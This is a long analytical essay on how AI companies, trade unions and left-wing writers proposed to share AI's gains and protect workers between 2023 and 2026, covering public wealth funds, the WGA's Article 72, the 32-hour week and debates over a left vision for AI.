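In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. The Decoder reports that the paper also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and automated labour, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to finance the fund. OpenAI's page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

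OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once been more specific. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, recalls his idea that companies above a certain value should give a public fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If companies issued new shares to do this, the original owners' stake would fall to half after about 28 years. The Meidner plan, which Swedish employers called confiscation, would have taken 35 years to reach that point in a company earning 10% on its equity.

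By July 2026 Altman's suggestion was much smaller. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that he was floating the idea of leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds. If those companies were together worth $10 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $500 billion, or about $1,500 for each American, and a fund that paid out 4% a year would send each of them about $60. Alaska's oil fund holds $91 billion for about 740,000 residents, or about $123,000 each. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) gives this year's dividend as only $1,200, because the fund also helps to pay for the state budget.

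Critics of OpenAI's paper focused on politics. OpenAI cited the New Deal as a model, but *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* argues that political force, not workshops and grants, won it. It adds that every proposal in OpenAI's paper resembles a bill that has already failed in Congress. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither point makes a public fund a bad idea, but a company that wants one could say how much it would contribute.

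Anthropic's proposals came out in June 2026. Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* went a little further than his January one, which called for progressive taxation without naming a rate. He now suggested paying for a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, again without a rate or an amount. He also supported wage insurance, which temporarily makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. He thinks people's need for meaning ultimately matters more than their need for income, but that society has to work it out and policy can't directly address it.

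The company's accompanying framework is the most detailed plan from either company. Anthropic (2026) matches its recommendations to the unemployment rate:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, partly in AI company shares; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that keep and retrain staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly payments to people whose benefits run out; rules that slow the pace of displacement |
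| Above historical peaks | Possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, worker ownership stakes, and taxes on AI use, consumption or capital gains |

The accounts would extend a federal scheme that opens one for each newborn, and they address Trammell and Patel's complaint that small savers can't buy into AI companies. But they take a long time to grow, as Anthropic concedes. The government puts $1,000 into each new account, which would become about $3,400 after 18 years at 7% a year. At a 4% payout, a person would need $300,000 to draw $12,000 a year, the amount the OpenResearch trial paid.

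Anthropic is vaguest about the worst case, unemployment above historical peaks, for which it writes that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" and lists candidates to study. In that case AI can do most paid work, so the detailed parts of the framework apply to a future in which advanced AI has not yet arrived or has not spread far. The company has committed $200 million to research on such policies and says it is willing to pay its fair share.

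Both companies would share income but leave control mostly unchanged. Shares normally carry votes, but OpenAI's description of its fund mentions only returns, and a citizen with an Anthropic-style account would own a tiny part of an AI company without gaining a real say in what it does. Anthropic would let the government block a model that poses a serious danger in one of four areas, such as biological weapons, and would support limits on the pace of job losses once unemployment neared 10%. Governments could use these powers to stop or delay a product, but boards and investors would still choose what to build and for whom. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public fund, introduced in the same month, directly addresses voting rights.

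Some mainstream economists have also begun to treat ownership as a policy question. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) include the ownership of capital among the possible responses to a rise in capital's share of income, alongside the more familiar option of taxing capital.

### Pay before jobs

Anthropic acknowledges that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse. Nuno Teles makes the Marxist version of this argument in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026). Like Benanav, he notes that earlier panics about automation coincided with high unemployment that had other causes. He adds that blaming the machines made recessions and austerity look natural. The current panic comes during high employment, and he thinks AI companies encourage it to impress investors.

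Teles revisits an old dispute over whether machines create as many jobs as they destroy. Early nineteenth-century optimists argued that labour-saving machines lower prices, leaving people money to spend on other things, and that workers then find jobs making those things and building the machines. Marx replied that a firm only buys a machine if making it takes less labour than it saves, so building machines can't absorb everyone they replace. But he accepted that investment elsewhere could create plenty of jobs, and Teles thinks the boom in data centres and power supply is doing so now.

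Teles thinks the danger is to workers' skill and pay. If software supplies the expertise, an employer can fill a skilled post with someone who has less training, or threaten to, so the post remains but pays less. The paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson describes much the same mechanism, expertise-levelling, without drawing on Marx. Teles wants workers to contest how employers use AI and to bring it under public control, so that it removes drudgery.

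The evidence so far fits only part of this. The most closely watched American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues first published in August 2025. Using records from a large payroll company, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The falls were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself instead of helping a person do it, which supports the case for steering. In an August 2026 revision, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but the gap for young workers had widened to 19%. That figure compares groups, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

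The 2025 version found that employers had adjusted mainly by changing how many people they employed, and much less by changing pay. For young workers at least, this is the reverse of the order Teles expects. He has a partial defence, because employers rarely cut the pay of staff they already have. The study also measures pay within an occupation, so its figures would not include the loss to a graduate who fails to get a programming job and earns less working in a shop.

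Longer-run data support him more. Korinek notes that American output per person has roughly doubled since 1980 while the median real wage has grown by barely 10%, though other price indices show more wage growth. Trammell and Patel put capital's recent share of income in American business at up to 44%, above the 20–40% range that held in rich countries for most of modern history. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cautions that much of the measured increase may come from housing and firms' higher mark-ups, not from machines.

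If Teles is right, Anthropic's framework would prompt action late, because its main trigger is the unemployment rate. It also recommends that governments watch wages and labour's share of income, but it sets no threshold for either. Pay could fall for years while unemployment stayed near 5% and the framework stayed in its first tier.

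## What trade unions propose, 2023 to 2026

Unions bargain over pay and conditions as well as jobs, so they could respond to AI long before unemployment rose. The big federations have published programmes on AI, and a few unions have won agreements that cover it. Most of their proposals concern the workplace as it is now.

### What the federations want

*Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, lists eight priorities and briefly describes the good outcome as a future of "good union jobs that have fair pay and better job quality". Employers would negotiate with unions before bringing in AI and give notice before cutting jobs. They would need workers' consent before collecting data on them. A person would review any automated decision about pay, discipline, hiring or firing, and the worker could appeal. In dangerous work, staff could overrule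 the software without fear of punishment.

Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) represents 47 unions with more than 5 million members. Its *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) asks for similar protections and goes further on money and control. It calls for a "digital dividend", by which it mainly means wider collective bargaining and higher taxes on wealth. At European level, UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, signed a joint declaration on AI with three banking employers' federations in 2024.

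| Demand | AFL-CIO, 2025 | TUC, 2025 | Banking declaration, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining | Negotiation before adoption; notice of job cuts | Impact assessment and consultation before adoption; a legal right to bargain over AI | Continuous talks on how banks use AI |
| Limits on surveillance | Consent to data collection; right of appeal | Access to one's own data; human review of important decisions | Monitoring limited and proportionate; no sale of workers' data |
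| Training | Union-run courses and apprenticeships | Compulsory employer spending; unions on skills bodies | In working hours |
| Share of the gains | No mechanism beyond bargaining | Bargained pay; capital gains tax at income tax rates; wealth taxes | None |
| Shorter hours | None | One thing bargaining might win | None |
| Seats on boards | None | A third of the board in companies with over 250 staff | None |

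Both federations also want unions to help decide which AI research the public pays for. This resembles the Lucas Plan, in which the workers themselves proposed what to make, but is more modest. The United States made a start with a 2022 law that gave unions a role in a new branch of the National Science Foundation, which signed a five-year partnership with the AFL-CIO in 2024. By August 2025 the TUC was warning that the Trump administration threatened such work.

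The TUC's best evidence that managers should listen to staff comes from the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers who act for poorer clients. In 2016, without consulting its case workers, the agency automated the assessment of barristers' claims. The software got 19% of claims wrong, against 3% for the case workers, and a union representative was central to finding the fault. This is a single case, which the TUC chose, and the software is far older than today's AI. But it shows why an employer might want to hear from the people whose work it is automating.

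In July 2026 the TUC (2026) repeated the argument, calling the routine exclusion of workers from these decisions a key barrier to useful adoption. It has also worked to train negotiators. Its *General Council Report 2026* (2026) describes a forum on bargaining over AI and a pilot project with nine education unions.

The AFL-CIO held a summit on AI in March 2026 and a convention in Minneapolis later in the year. According to People's World's *Major resolutions passed by AFL-CIO reflect strong, growing labor movement*, one convention resolution combined an industrial policy with guardrails on AI and a call for new jobs in climate-resilient infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution from AFSCME, the main union of state and local government staff, says that federal legislation has left states and cities short of money and that many officials use AI as an excuse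 to cut services and jobs. If so, workers can lose their jobs even where the technology works poorly.

### The writers' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text not count as source material, and that nobody train AI on writers' work. The result was Article 72 of the contract, which has seven paragraphs and which the WGA (2023) published in full.

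Paragraph A defines generative AI as software that learns patterns from data and produces content, which excludes older tools such as those for visual effects. Paragraph B establishes that AI is not a writer, so AI output cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit.

Paragraph C covers the case that worried writers most, in which a studio generates a script and hires someone to fix it. A rewrite normally pays less than a new screenplay, but under paragraph C the studio must tell the writer that the text came from AI and pay as if the text did not exist. In the contract's example, if Writer A rewrites an AI screenplay, the studio owes A the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement for starting with no assigned material. A also keeps the credit and the rights that come with original work. If Writer B later revises A's version,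 B gets only the ordinary rewrite minimum, because B is working from a human draft.

This removes most of the saving from an AI first draft. Because the paragraph covers only unpublished AI text, a studio could have avoided it by putting the text on a website and then treating it like a novel it was adapting. The companies therefore promised not to publish AI text for that purpose.

Under paragraph D, writers need the company's consent to use AI, and the company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. Paragraph E prevents a company from requiring a writer to use a program like ChatGPT to write, though the company can require the use of a plagiarism checker. Paragraph F leaves training unresolved, with each side reserving its legal rights. Paragraph G entitles the guild to meet each company at least twice a year to discuss its current and planned use of AI.

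So the guild won its demand on source material and part of its demand on writing, but not its demand on training. Article 72 protects the price of a script, but not the number of scripts studios buy from people. It does not forbid a studio to film an AI script without hiring a writer. Copyright law is probably a bigger deterrent, since the United States does not protect text that a machine wrote alone.

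The contract for May 2026 to May 2030 keeps all of this and changes only paragraph G. The new text requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts for training AI (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, including any payment to writers, but it cannot veto the licence or insist on payment.

The duty to notify is also narrow. It applies only if the company is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the AI system is commercial, open to the public and will create new works. A studio that trains its own private model, or passes its scripts to a sister company, owes the guild no notice under this clause.

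According to the WGA's summary, the main issue in 2026 was the health fund rather than AI, partly because a shrinking industry had left fewer jobs. The contraction has several causes besides AI, but it shows the limit of Article 72, which doesn't help writers who can't get hired. The contract also lasts four years, a long time to leave the AI rules unchanged when models improve every few months.

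### The banking declaration

According to the TUC, the declaration UNI signed is the first comprehensive agreement on AI for a whole sector in the EU. Its first principle is that humans stay in control. Employees have a right not to face decisions with serious consequences "based solely and exclusively on automated variables". People must oversee decisions on hiring, promotion, performance and discipline, and workers can challenge those decisions. The right not to face fully automated decisions adds little, because EU data protection law already includes a similar one. Employers might also satisfy it by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends.

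Employees get a more definite commitment on training. Banks must provide the training staff need to adapt, during working hours, and the two sides jointly call for public money to help pay for it. The monitoring clauses are softer. Surveillance should be limited, transparent and proportionate, and should respect existing agreements and law. Banks should collect only relevant data, and "workers' data should not be sold".

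Under the last part, the European organisations monitor the declaration, national unions and employers adapt it to their countries' laws, and individual banks apply it, with the help of European works councils in multinational banks. The signatories planned a full evaluation towards the end of their 2025–2026 programme.

The declaration covers far more people than the writers' contract but binds employers much less. A writer can take a studio to arbitration if it pays the rewrite rate for fixing an AI script, while a bank clerk in Lisbon mostly depends on how Portuguese unions and banks apply the declaration. None of the clauses the TUC describes guarantees a job, a pay rise or a shorter week.

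### The 32-hour week

The boldest recent programme on the labour side came from politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions (HELP) committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* on 6 October 2025, nine days before the AFL-CIO published its principles.

Its main claim is that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, about three in five, within ten years. The staff got this figure by giving ChatGPT the federal government's job descriptions and asking which tasks machines could take over. ChatGPT predicted the loss of 89% of fast-food and counter jobs, 64% of accounting jobs and 47% of lorry-driving jobs. The staff acknowledged the method's limitations and called the result one potential future. The method can't support a much stronger claim, because a chatbot's guess about which tasks machines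 could do is little evidence of when employers will buy them. ChatGPT also made much the same mistake as Srnicek and Williams about which jobs would be automated first, since it expected cleaners to lose a larger share of their jobs (61%) than software developers (54%).

The proposals do not depend on the forecast. One is a standard working week of 32 hours with no loss of pay. The sociologist Juliet Schor, who worked on the large four-day-week trial, supported it in testimony to the committee three days later. *Statement by Juliet Schor* (2025) describes it as a significant part of how to share AI's gains.

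If AI raises output per hour by 25%, then 32 hours produce as much as 40 did, because 32 × 1.25 = 40. Weekly pay stays the same, so hourly pay also rises by 25% and the wage cost per unit of output doesn't change. Workers take the whole gain as time, which leaves none of it for higher weekly pay or profit.

The result changes if productivity rises by more or less than 25%. Suppose the firm that earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages moves to 32 hours on full pay and can sell whatever it makes at the old price.

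| Rise in output per hour | Firm's income | Wages | Left for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 10% | 88 | 60 | 28 |
| 25% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 100% | 160 | 60 | 100 |

In the first two rows, profits partly fund the shorter week. The Senate staff would defend that because they think workers are owed for past productivity gains. By their figures, productivity has risen 150% since 1973, while the average worker's real weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30. The pay figure covers production and non-supervisory workers, and it slightly overstates how badly their pay has done. Their average week is about three hours shorter than in 1973, so their hourly pay has done better than their weekly pay.

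In the last two rows, the owners keep all the gains beyond the first 25% rise in output per hour. If machines doubled output per hour, workers would need a 20-hour week to take the whole gain as free time. A 32-hour law would therefore give workers a fixed, one-time gain, and advanced AI would soon make it out of date.

Productivity also takes fifteen years to rise by 25% if it grows at 1.5% a year, which is ordinary for a rich country, and seven and a half years at 3%. Over that time, workers would be giving up a 25% pay rise for their free day. Some work hardly speeds up at all. A hospital ward that needs 1,600 hours of nursing a week can cover them with 40 nurses working 40 hours each, but needs 50 if they work 32. That is good for anyone looking for work, but the ward has to find a quarter more money for wages.

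A law can shorten the working week more easily than it can guarantee "no loss in pay" for long. American law enforces the 40-hour week by making employers pay time and a half beyond it. If the threshold fell to 32 hours and weekly pay stayed the same, an employer who kept someone on for 40 hours would owe 37.5% more, which is a strong reason to shorten hours. But employers can give smaller rises in later years until they have recovered the cost.

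The staff also proposed taxing robots, more than doubling union membership, and requiring large companies to transfer at least 20% of their stock to funds for their workers over ten years. Under the Meidner plan, the workers' stake in a company earning 10% on its equity would have reached about 18% in that time and then continued to grow. Workers would also elect at least 45% of the board under the staff's proposal. As with the TUC's proposal for a third of seats, shareholders could still win any vote on which they were united.

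### Jobs now or less work later

Critics complain that unions defend the jobs people have now and never describe a society with much less work. The unions' documents largely support this criticism. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026) adds "Not Replace Them" in its full title. The TUC's *C11 AI and the future world of work, including finance sector*, a motion for its annual Congress, holds that "AI should enhance work – not replace it", and Usdaw's *TUC 2025* (2025) reports that delegates unanimously backed a motion to that effect. Dockers on America's coasts have won contracts that protect them from being replaced by machines. A post-work writer would ask why anyone should want to keep those jobs if machines could do them and the dockers could keep the pay.

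Unions were less cautious in 2018. At its 150th Congress that year, the TUC called for the gains from AI and robots to go toward shorter weeks and higher pay, as Personnel Today's *Use technology to work shorter weeks not bully workers* reported. Eight in ten workers in the TUC's survey wanted to work less. By 2025, shorter hours were only one item in a list of things that bargaining might win.

This is partly because the TUC does not expect most work to disappear. It considers a rapid collapse in employment unlikely and asks the government to plan for several scenarios. Yet the slogan about enhancing work does not cover one of the TUC's own examples. London has 105,000 private-hire drivers, and the government expects self-driving vehicles to create 40,000 jobs. Even if London drivers got all those jobs, 65,000 drivers would be left without one. The TUC proposes better benefits and retraining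 for them. These are sensible measures, but they fall far short of a vision of a good life without driving.

The unions reply that bargaining power decides who gains from any technology, so describing the future matters less than having the power to negotiate it. The Stand's *Claiming workers' seat at the AI table* (2025) asks what might have happened if the Luddites, who broke textile machines in early nineteenth-century England, had been able to negotiate over the machines. They could hardly do so legally, since Parliament had banned unions. The historian Eric Hobsbawm later called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot".

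The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, makes a similar argument in *Strike while AI is hot* (May 2026). In a survey it cites, half the workers had no say in decisions about AI at work, and one in five thought AI was making their job worse. One in 25 said they had already lost a job to AI, though they may know only the reason their employer gave.

The reply is right about most technologies so far. The spinning machine, the shipping container and the computer all left employers needing large numbers of workers, who could then strike for a share of the gains. The reply is much weaker for advanced AI, because a strike works by stopping the employer's business. The studios settled in 2023 because they had no other good source of scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios little, and unions could have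 the least power over the technology they bargain hardest over.

The best answer to this is in IPPR's title. Unions should use their power while they have it to win things that will outlast it. Shares and public funds suit this better than contracts and consultation rights, which expire or depend on having a job, but the AFL-CIO asks for neither shares nor public funds in its principles. The 20% stake proposed by the Senate staff would last, but it would go to the workers of each large company. An AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may employ only a few thousand well-paid people. They would gain a great deal, while a home carer or a public-school teacher would get nothing.

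The staff included one proposal for people who no longer have a job to bargain over. Workers laid off because of AI would receive "substantial" severance in shares of the company that replaced them, though the staff did not suggest how many shares.

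## The dispute over whether the left has a vision for AI, 2024 to 2026

Left-wing writers and magazines can't reply, as trade unions can, that describing the distant future is not their job, and some of them have complained about the lack of a vision themselves. In early 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely posted *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* on the web forum LessWrong ("x risk" is short for existential risk). He had just written the Jacobin story, which was about whether AI could wipe out humanity. He wrote in the post that the left mostly "isn't seriously engaging with AI" and was giving up a chance to shape it.

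### A forum on utopia

In December 2024 *Boston Review*, an American magazine of politics and ideas, ran *The AI We Deserve*, a forum on where the utopian vision for AI was. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, wrote the lead essay, and the musician Brian Eno wrote the first of eight replies.

Morozov divided AI's critics into two camps. The "realists" think AI is here to stay and want to make it more transparent, more widely available or publicly run. The "refuseniks" think its origins in Cold War military research have tainted it beyond repair. He thought both camps wrongly treated today's AI as the only possible kind, and asked what computer scientists might have built if the Cold War had never shaped their work.

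According to Morozov, early AI researchers modelled AI on a diligent office worker who pursues other people's goals, because the armies, companies and government departments that paid for the research wanted that. His alternative comes from an essay by the radio engineer Hans Otto Storm, who imagined a Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones with nothing much on his mind. The man notices a stone that would make a good spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. Morozov called this kind of intelligence "ecological reason". He doubted that a machine could have it, but thought technology could help people exercise it.

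Morozov's example was a language-learning app that he built in less than an afternoon, though he cannot code, by linking three AI services. In fifteen minutes it gave him sixty short stories in six languages, with audio. But one of the services cost $99 a month, and the companies behind them had no reason to let learners reuse stories that the models had already written for others. He wanted to gather thousands of such half-finished programs on public, "socialized" infrastructure. The example shows how someone might enjoy AI more vividly than most left-wing writing does, but it doesn't extend beyond an afternoon to a working life. Morozov did not say who would build the infrastructure or what it would cost.

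Morozov took his political examples from Latin America in the early 1970s. Besides Chile's Project Cybersyn, he described the Argentinian scientist Oscar Varsavsky, who wanted to use computers to work out the costs and consequences of several styles of national development so that citizens could choose among them. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, asked in reply what the equivalent political project would be now. Morozov answered that it would be a national, sometimes regional, search for non-capitalist paths of development, and conceded that what to do about the United States was "no easy question".

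Other contributors were more practical. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defended ordinary problem-solving and argued that governments and civil society should build AI models as public infrastructure. They pointed to BLOOM, which a research collaboration released in 2022, and to SEA-LION, the Singapore government's model for Southeast Asian languages. The writer Edward Ongweso Jr. wanted to tax venture capitalists' gains, restrict their access to pension money, and set up a National Investment Authority, a public body designed by the law professor Saule Omarova to buy stakes in public projects. His most ambitious suggestion was that the state could seize data centres and either run them or shut them down. He admitted it was unclear how anyone would defeat the companies in the way.

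Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, retold an argument between two Luddites from an account he thinks is embellished. John Booth, an apprentice saddlemaker, said that machines could be a blessing "if society were differently constituted". George Mellor interrupted him with "If, if, if!" and asked what use such sermons were to starving men. Merchant sympathised with both men. He thought a democratic movement might redirect AI towards useful things such as predicting proteins, but must also be free to switch generative AI off.

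### The autocomplete argument

In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals had stopped thinking about the technology's future because they had convinced themselves it was fake. He quoted writers in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 who described chatbots as programs that predict or rearrange words without understanding them. Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

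Kagan-Kans reasoned that if AI is only autocomplete, something else must explain the trillions of dollars going into it. The usual explanation is fraud, as in *The AI Con* (2025) by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. And if AI is a fraud, nobody has to plan for it, because the bubble will burst on its own. In autumn 2025 a writer in n+1 predicted that progress would stall. A few weeks later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much better models. As a result of this thinking, Kagan-Kans wrote, hardly anyone on the left was asking what form a basic income should take or whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence. He named Aaron Bastani as an exception.

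He traced the belief to a split among researchers. Those who expected rapid progress tended to join companies, which had the computing power, so people who trust universities more than companies mostly hear from the sceptics who stayed in academia.

Bender, who works at the University of Washington, is the most influential of those sceptics. A language model learns by adjusting itself to get better at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Bender argues that text is only form, or marks on a page, whereas meaning connects the marks to things in the world and to what a speaker is trying to do. She concludes that a model trained on text alone "cannot in principle" learn meaning.

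In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a story about an octopus to argue that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. The octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean.

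People who repeat the phrase usually also conclude that a machine without understanding can't do anything difficult and new, but Bender's argument does not support this. A result from October 2026 contradicts it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a set of on–off switches and a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and asks whether any setting satisfies all the conditions. The hypothesis was that the time a program needs for the hardest such puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm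 for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that one of its Claude models had found the core algorithm with no human input.

A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, however fluent the writing. And many earlier results in computer science had assumed that the hypothesis was true, so a machine that only continued existing text in the most likely way would have produced text that assumed it too.

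Bender could reply that a proof is a string of symbols, and that a program can produce one without knowing what any symbol refers to. She may be right, and no theorem could settle the matter, because her claim doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. But a socialist planning for advanced AI needs to know which jobs machines can do, and for the same reason her claim is no help with that. Her premise that models are trained on text alone is also out of date. Developers now train them on images too, and reward them when their code runs or their answers are correct.

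In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, an angry reply to Kagan-Kans in Aftermath, the critic Gita Jackson defends the autocomplete view. Jackson argues that simple arithmetic done billions of times is still just arithmetic, and that chatbots often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". A similar argument would show that brains can't think, since a single nerve cell doesn't do much either. Models miscount letters because they read text in chunks of several letters, and by 2026 the better ones had mostly stopped making this mistake.

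Kagan-Kans is less convincing about the left as a whole. Four magazines are a small sample, and he leaves out Jacobin, which had put the extinction debate on its cover. He also doesn't mention the Boston Review forum, where Morozov had written that the position of those who expected AI to fail was "in crisis" and called the app he built from three AI services the most powerful language-learning tool he had ever used. Even Doctorow, Kagan-Kans's main example of a dismissive leftist, had imagined a fully automated communist society in *Walkaway*. But that novel and most of the post-work books came out before ChatGPT, so the accusation fits the left's response to language models better than its longer record.

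Kagan-Kans also finds it absurd that left-wing critics think managers will replace workers with machines that can't do the work. But managers sometimes do this. The TUC gives the example of the Legal Aid Agency, whose software got far more barristers' claims wrong than its case workers did.

### Winning without a programme

Merchant replied in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He pointed out that polls routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions have often stopped data centres, and that laws to rein in AI have majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. He added that the public had cheered the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters. He gave much of the credit to unions, environmental groups and left-wing artists, though he acknowledged that AI executives had helped by saying publicly that they meant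 to automate the world's jobs. He suspected that people who call the left ignorant of AI want to change the subject.

Merchant accepts that AI has some uses. In a conversation that the Carnegie Endowment transcribed, he said that few people dispute that it can write code. But everything on his list is something the left has stopped, limited or made unpopular, and a movement could win all those fights without deciding what it would do with machines that could take over most jobs. Some on the far left share this worry. In *Missing from the Future*, the communist blogger jodi7768 calls the campaigns against data centres meaningful but complains that they never get beyond the environment and the cost of living. The blogger lists six possible responses to AI (ignore, refuse, adapt, embrace, regulate or seize) and concedes that seizing AI would take a communist revolution, which is unlikely to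 happen soon.

Catherine Bracy's *The Critics are Right* mostly takes Kagan-Kans's side, although she has as good a claim as anyone to be winning. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than forty labour, civil rights and consumer groups that works on AI regulation in California. She thinks the left has gained ground largely because the AI industry behaves so badly. Progressives talk about "algorithmic bias" and "surveillance capitalism", she writes, while the right talks about people's children, relationships and sense of self. She says the most compelling case for regulation she has heard came from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. She thinks Sanders and a few Democrats, such as Chris Murphy and Pete Buttigieg, tell better stories than the rest of their side, but that even they don't explain "what AI could be if we do it right".

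Bracy argues that it makes no political difference whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is close, because the left needs a programme, a story and a vision either way. That need is real, but what the programme should contain depends heavily on how close AGI is. If most people will still have jobs in twenty years, notice periods, retraining and a shorter working week would help them a great deal. If they won't, the left has to settle who owns the machines while workers still have the power to strike.

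*The left need sharper AI politics*, a column in The New York Times, asks the left to choose between defending human jobs, even inefficient ones, for the sake of dignity or workers' power, and taxing AI's growth to pay for a universal income. The columnist expects the left's existing organisations to defend jobs, starting with unionised ones in the public sector. A country could combine the two approaches by protecting jobs for ten years while building up a public fund, but someone would have to specify which jobs, for how long, and how big the fund should be.

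Gita Jackson doubts that the left needs a vision for AI at all. Jackson writes that leftists like plenty of technology, including fast trains and mRNA vaccines, and judge each invention by whether it improves their lives, while AI has so far mainly benefited the people selling it. In Jackson's view, a world that runs on Marx's slogan about abilities and needs requires solidarity, not advanced machines. Aaron Benanav made a similar argument in 2020, writing that existing technology was enough to guarantee everyone the basics. This view is coherent but leaves open what to do about the AI that companies are building in the meantime.

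A rarer kind of reply defends AI on left-wing grounds. According to Clawdbytes' *The left wing case for AI* (2026), a summary of an essay by Goedecke, institutions take a complaint seriously when it is calm and grammatical and cites a regulator or a law. People usually learn to write that way through the right schooling, but a chatbot can do it for anyone and tell them which regulator to contact. This could matter more to a tenant with a bad landlord than anything in the Boston Review forum. The benefit could fade, though, since an office that receives ten times as many well-written complaints may stop treating good writing as a reason to answer.

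### "People's AI" or refusal

Morozov's two camps debated each other in April 2026 at Take Back Tech, a conference in Atlanta. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some argued for a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control, while others said the technology was irredeemably imperial. The phrase "people's AI" doesn't specify who would own the technology instead, so it could mean a model run by a government laboratory, one run by a cooperative, or one that is free to download.

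In June, people at Netroots Nation in Philadelphia, which describes itself as the largest annual conference for progressives, argued about AI, mostly about whether campaigners should use it themselves. At one workshop, about half the participants raised their hands to say they used it regularly, and about half to say it caused more problems than it solved. When a panellist asked whether there were tasks that AI should never handle, someone in the audience shouted "everything". Protesters with signs reading "AI don't vote" interrupted a demonstration of new tools. A speaker warned that funders and clients would soon expect staff to use AI for some tasks, whether or not they wanted to.

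A few people there suggested as a compromise that progressive groups use small open-source models, perhaps running on their own computers and on renewable power. This would keep their data private, use less energy and avoid dependence on the big companies. As Dean Jackson notes, a compromise about tools can't settle what the Democratic Party should do about those companies. Models of that size are also unlikely to do most paid work, so the proposal is more a sensible policy for a campaign office than a vision of a future with advanced AI. jodi7768 is suspicious because the early web also promised participation and decentralisation, and a few billionaires ended up owning much of it.

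### Counting visions and voters

People outside the left have been more systematic about collecting visions. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, worry a great deal about AI, and in 2026 one of them drew up a map of positive visions for the world after AGI. It has five main clusters:

- AI makes everyone so rich that cooperating pays better than fighting.
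- Different communities live as they choose, and anyone can leave.
- Humanity puts off permanent decisions until it understands its own values better.
- AI successors take most of the universe and leave people a guaranteed portion.
- AI systems work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

The next five entries are shorter and cover dividing the cosmos between different kinds of values, ending suffering through biology, enhancing people within limits, merging with machines, and keeping humans in charge of decisions.

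None of the ten comes from socialists, progressives or unions, and none is mainly about who owns the machines or how long people work. The left appears only through Banks's Culture novels, which the map lists as recommended fiction. A footnote on Plurality, a programme for technology that helps people cooperate across social differences, is a borderline case. One of Plurality's founders is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, who also wrote a reply for the Boston Review forum. Morozov complained that Tang had overlooked non-capitalist alternatives, so he at least would not count Plurality as left-wing.

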